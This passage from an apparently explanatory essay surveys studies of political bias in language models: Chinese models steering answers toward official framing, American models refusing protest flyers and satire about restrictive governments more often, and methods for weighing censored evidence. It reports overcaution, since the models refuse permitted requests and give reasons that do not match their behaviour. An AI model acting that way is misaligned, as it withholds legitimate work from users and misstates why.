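In English, Qwen was no more likely than the American models to write a wholly favourable text. Switching to Chinese made all four models more favourable, but the Chinese models shifted more. Lim and Röttger measured how much the mix of favourable, neutral and critical texts changed when they varied only the language or only the developer's country. On a scale where 0 means no change, the average was 0.0663 for language and 0.0559 for country, so language mattered about a fifth more overall. Language mattered most on Chinese topics such as Xi's approach to governance, while the developer's country mattered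 more on American topics such as US economic policy.

On the US-related issues, DeepSeek wrote mostly or wholly critical texts 19 per cent of the time in English and 30 per cent in Chinese. GPT-4o-mini was slightly less critical in Chinese than in English. Some of these issues, such as panda diplomacy, reveal little about a model's attitude to the United States. All four models are also old, and the developer's country is a proxy for many factors, including the country's laws and the developer's choice of training text.

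### Chinese framing in answers about other countries

Some Chinese models bring in China's official positions even when the question is about somewhere else. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports a test by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank that studies Asia, which asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries and about Taiwan. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then turned to the leadership of the Communist Party and a "shared future for mankind".

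On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to official Chinese messages in about a third of its English answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter, whatever the country's relations with China. Across all topics and all four models, excluding Taiwan, the study flagged 551 of 5,760 English answers, or about one in ten. The models gave normal answers to questions about food, geography and most economic subjects.

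On the ten most sensitive topics, asking in Mandarin raised the average share of answers with substantial Chinese framing from 24 to 59 per cent.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Qwen's steady result suggests that a Chinese developer can avoid most of this. On Taiwan, though, Qwen did worst, and when asked about the island's cuisine, it began its answer by saying that Taiwan belongs to China. China's content rules probably explain much of the pattern, but the study can't confirm that. Each question was run only once, Claude scored the answers, and the models were accessed through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions.

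Nigeria was one of the countries in the test. A user who asked one of these models whether Nigeria should bring back its petrol subsidy would probably get a normal answer about costs. But a good answer also has to address protests and corruption in the old scheme, and Kimi often changed the subject when these topics came up.

CEIAS found that this behaviour depended on the topic and hardly at all on the country. But Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional place. The two findings are compatible because CEIAS asked for information and counted answers that drifted to China, while Liu and colleagues counted refusals, including refusals to help people organise. For example, the same model can recite official positions when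 asked about Estonia and refuse to help organise a protest only if it is in Beijing.

### Criticising leaders

American models also treat restrictive governments more gently in some ways. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six developers in March 2026. The Board reviews Meta's content decisions, its money comes from a trust that Meta funded, and one of the models was Meta's. The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

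The models refused 14 per cent of requests for a protest flyer or satirical limerick when the request concerned a permissive place, and 34 per cent when it concerned a restrictive one. The rates were 16 and 59 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and zero and 30 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, while Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests. The Board sent every request in English from an Australian address, so no Thai or Saudi law applied to the user.

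Euronews (*AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones*, 2026) and ABC News both covered this study on 16 July. ABC News also described the separate language study by Waight and colleagues. The Euronews headline is a little misleading, because three of the five permissive places were Chile, Japan and Taiwan.

The reasons models give are a poor guide to why they refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined all five requests for a flyer about Xi, sometimes saying that it didn't write such material about any political leader, but it wrote all five about Donald Trump. Models probably don't simply follow local law either. Taiwan protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan's leaders and institutions, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other permissive places. Caution about anything related to China may be a better explanation.

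The models were as likely to give opinions about restrictive governments as about permissive ones, but they were less likely to say that the user should support a restrictive government or that there were good reasons to join a protest against it. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57 per cent mentioned risk in the answer or the reasoning behind it, compared with 12 per cent of such answers for permissive places. An adviser should consider whether protesters have a good case separately from whether protesting is safe, but these models conflated the two.

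### What an assistant can use instead

An assistant can still learn from a censored debate if it knows what censors usually remove. Liu and colleagues review research which found that Chinese censors leave up much criticism, even when it is harsh, and concentrate on removing posts that could lead people to act together. Rulers have a reason to allow complaints because they can learn from them what is going wrong. The complaints about the retirement age are therefore probably real, but the assistant can infer almost nothing from the absence of a campaign. The government's own position is also evidence of what is likely to happen.

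Exile and underground sources can supply facts that the state hides, such as the names of prisoners or the text of a secret order. They are a poor guide to what most people want, because people who leave or resist are not typical. Some also have reasons to mislead. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a group led by the exile politician Ahmed Chalabi introduced American officials to defectors whose stories about weapons proved false. An assistant can rely on exiles for specific claims that others have checked, and should present their policy proposals as the views of one group.

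International bodies' general findings on pensions or fuel prices are still useful where the local press isn't free, but their figures for a country often come from its government. In 2022 the economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of night-time lights and estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35 per cent. By that estimate, true growth of 3 per cent would be reported as about 4 per cent.

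Private polling can measure goals, which neither exiles nor the IMF can do, but people may hide their views from a pollster. A list experiment reduces the danger. Researchers split respondents into two random groups and show one group several harmless statements. The other group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so no individual reveals a view on the sensitive one. Then

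share who agree with the sensitive statement = average count with it − average count without it

If the averages are 2.6 and 2.0, about 60 per cent agree. The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and counts that typically differ from the group's average by 1, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with about 2 if the same 2,000 people had answered directly.

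In China, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90 per cent of people expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but they estimated support at between 50 and 70 per cent using list experiments. In Russia in 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues found that most of Vladimir Putin's support was genuine. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that people under an authoritarian government secretly oppose it, or that a direct poll is accurate. Polls about one policy, such as the retirement age, may be more honest than polls about the leader, but researchers would have to test that too.

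None of these sources replaces a free debate, so the assistant should tell the user what is missing. OpenAI has promised a notice when the law makes ChatGPT leave something out, but here the gap is in the evidence itself. On the retirement age, an assistant could say:

> Many Chinese economists favour a higher retirement age because the population is ageing and pension funds are under strain. I can't tell how far the public agrees. Many people complained online in 2024, but China bans independent unions and censors calls to protest, so organised opposition wouldn't be visible. Research from other countries suggests that raising the age helps pension finances but is hard on people in heavy manual work, who often can't keep working. If you care most about those workers, you may prefer to raise the age only for office jobs, or to allow earlier pensions after long careers.

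The notice is two sentences long and covers only the part of the question that censorship affects. A warning about the Communist Party in every answer about Chinese pensions or railways would annoy readers, and they would learn to skip it. Developers should also ask the assistant the same question in the country's language and in English, and look for facts that appear in only one answer.

### Risks to the user

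Thai law punishes insulting the king with three to 15 years in prison for each offence. A user in Bangkok who asks for a satirical poem about the king could be in danger if the police search her phone, while a user in Brisbane faces little risk. If the assistant refuses both requests to protect the user in Bangkok, it denies the poem to the user in Brisbane as well. It also decides for the Thai user whether to take the risk, which she may understand far better than the assistant does.

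A better default is to answer factual and policy questions fully in both cases, and to mention the law briefly when a request could expose someone to punishment. If a user asks whether Thailand should reform its insult law, the assistant should explain the arguments. If the user wants a leaflet to hand out in Bangkok, the assistant should state the penalty first and avoid naming people it could incriminate. It can then leave the decision to the user.

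The assistant should avoid asking where the user lives, even to judge the danger, because the reply creates a record that somebody could later demand or steal. It can say "if you are in Thailand" instead. For the same reason, it shouldn't save a user's views on a government for later conversations unless the user asks it to.

### Who decides which debates are free

This requires someone to decide which countries restrict public debate, and most of the people who publish such ratings live in the West. The Oversight Board used ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that has long depended on US government money. A Chinese or Saudi official could fairly ask why the US government should have any say in which countries' public opinion counts.

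An assistant can answer much of this objection by relying on observable acts instead of a country's overall score. It can ask whether people have gone to prison for arguing one side of the question, whether authorities have deleted that side's articles, and whether its supporters are allowed to form a party or a union. The Oversight Board's own rule was similar, since it required both a law and evidence of enforcement. Citizens of the country can check such facts and dispute them.

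The assistant should also consider how freely people can debate the particular topic, not only how free the country is. Freedom House rates Thailand "not free", yet Thais have argued openly for years about rice subsidies, and politicians have won and lost power partly over them. An assistant can follow that debate almost as it would in a democracy, but it can't do the same on the powers of the monarchy.

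Democracies face the same questions. In the ratings that Li and colleagues used, the US government's foreign broadcasters, including Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, moved from "independent" to "controlled" in 2025. The researchers applied the 2025 labels to every year, so an article that Voice of America published in 2015 counts as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the English figure still rose from 33 to 82 per cent, but the relabelling shows how much a label can depend on its date. The ratings also put all of South Africa's state media pages in the controlled group. South African newspapers criticise the government freely, however, so public debate can be free even where the state controls a broadcaster.

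Private ownership can narrow a debate too. In 2018, owners friendly to Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, gave more than 400 news outlets to a single foundation. In the same year the American company Sinclair had presenters at dozens of its local television stations read the same script about false news. An assistant that counted outlets would treat one owner's message as hundreds of independent opinions. It could count owners instead, using

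effective number of voices = 1 ÷ Σ s²

where s is each owner's share of the audience. If one owner has 60 per cent and four others have 10 per cent each, the effective number is 1 ÷ (0.36 + 0.04), or 2.5 instead of 5. The same principle applies to China, where an assistant should count a scripted article once, however many newspapers printed it.

Where media are concentrated but not censored, an assistant can still find the arguments that the largest outlets leave out by looking elsewhere. Other Americans could mock the Sinclair script on television the next day, and Hungarian critics of Orbán could publish online and stand for election. In a country that jails people for making an argument, an assistant may find nobody making it publicly.

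A democratic government can also put pressure on the models themselves. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes a policy that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026 on AI companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in answer to factual questions. Few people would defend such distortions, but a regulator that decides which answers are ideological could discourage accurate criticism of its own government. Observable acts are again the best test, such as whether the Commission punishes companies for answers that embarrass the administration, and whether courts overturn those punishments.
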